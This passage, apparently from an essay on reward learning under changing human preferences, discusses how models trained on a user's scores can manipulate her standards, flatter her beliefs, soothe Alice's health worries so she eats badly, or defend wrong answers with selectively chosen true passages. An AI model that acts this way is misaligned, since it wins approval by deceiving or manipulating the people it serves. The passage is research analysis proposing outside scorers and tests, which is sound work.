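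Training in rounds on fresh scores is closer to real-time reward. The risk is smaller if the developer rewards each letter only with its own score, because the update then gives a letter no credit for making the tenant easier to please next month. But a letter could still persuade her as she reads it. If the developer instead rewards every turn with a single score for the whole conversation, an early reply that lowers her standards gets credit for the higher score at the end. Carroll and colleagues call a short horizon a useful but imperfect safeguard.

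Long-term satisfaction has the same weakness as real-time reward. In another of their examples, Alice asks an assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. The assistant learns that soothing her worries about her health makes her happier than reminding her of them, so she ends up truly satisfied but eating badly.

Carroll and colleagues compared eight definitions of what a model should aim for when preferences change. Some gave the model a reason to influence people in undesirable ways, and others were so cautious that doing nothing was often the only acceptable action. They also showed that changing the story behind an example, while keeping its mathematics the same, can make the influence seem welcome. A formula that uses only the tenant's scores therefore cannot distinguish learning from manipulation.

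The difference must come from how her standards changed. We might prefer the later standards because the tenant has more experience with her landlord by then, and people often learn what they like by seeing good examples. A friend who writes good letters would influence her taste too, and few people would call that manipulation. But we might prefer the earlier standards because the training rewards the model for pleasing her, so a change that makes her easier to please deserves suspicion.

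Her approval of the change can't settle the matter, because Bob and Alice would approve of theirs too. Two better tests are whether she was given true information that she could check, and whether she would object if she knew how the model had influenced her. True information can still mislead if it is selective. Wen and colleagues found that models defended wrong answers with real passages picked from the story.

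If the tenant prefers firm letters because one of them worked, the developer can reasonably train on her new scores. If her only reason is something the model told her, someone should check that claim before the developer uses scores that depend on it. But many changes of taste have no reason that anyone could check. In those cases, training on her later scores carries some risk of manipulation, while keeping to the earlier scores may ignore something she has learned.

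### Separating the partner from the scorer

The teacher in this loop is particularly exposed because she also talks with the model. Her prompts contain her own beliefs, so a reply that agrees with those beliefs also agrees with the person scoring it. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that sycophancy is worse when the same person writes the prompt and judges the replies, but they have not tested this.

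Bhattacharjee and colleagues' data loosely fit the conjecture. Of their three datasets, Chatbot Arena, where users vote on replies to their own prompts, had by far the strongest preference for agreement with invalid moral claims. But the datasets also differ in their users, topics and instructions, so the comparison is weak evidence.

One remedy is to have someone else score the replies. An outsider has no stake in the tenant's claim about the three days and hasn't spent weeks getting used to the model's style. But an outsider may share the teacher's misconception, and can also be persuaded by a wrong reply. In Wen and colleagues' study, the people who accepted wrong answers had not written the questions. The facts therefore still need to be checked when an outsider does the scoring.

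The outsider also knows less about what the tenant wants. If the model is for her own use, replacing her scores would remove the judgement that matters most. It makes more sense for her to score tone and usefulness, and for someone who has not talked with the model to check whether each reply accepted a false claim. With two teachers, each could score replies to the other's prompts, although the policy would then learn a mixture of their tastes.

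An outsider can also help measure whether the tenant has grown fond of the model's style. In round four of the earlier example, she gave the old letters 66 and the new ones 70. If an outsider scores the same letters blind and also finds the new ones about 4 points better, the improvement is probably real. If the outsider finds no difference, the tenant may have grown attached to the style, or the letters may have improved in a way that only she cares about. To tell these apart, the developer can check how well the tenant and the outsider agreed about the letters from round one.

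Testing the conjecture directly would take fairly little work. People would write prompts that contain their own beliefs, and a fact-checker would pick out the prompts whose beliefs are false. For each of these, the writer and a group of outsiders would choose between a reply that agrees with the belief and one that corrects it. If writers choose agreement 60% of the time and outsiders 50%, about 390 choices from each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference, assuming the choices are independent. At 30 seconds per choice, each group would need just over three hours in total. The choices should come from many people, because with only one writer and one outsider, the difference might only show that one of them knows more about the topic.
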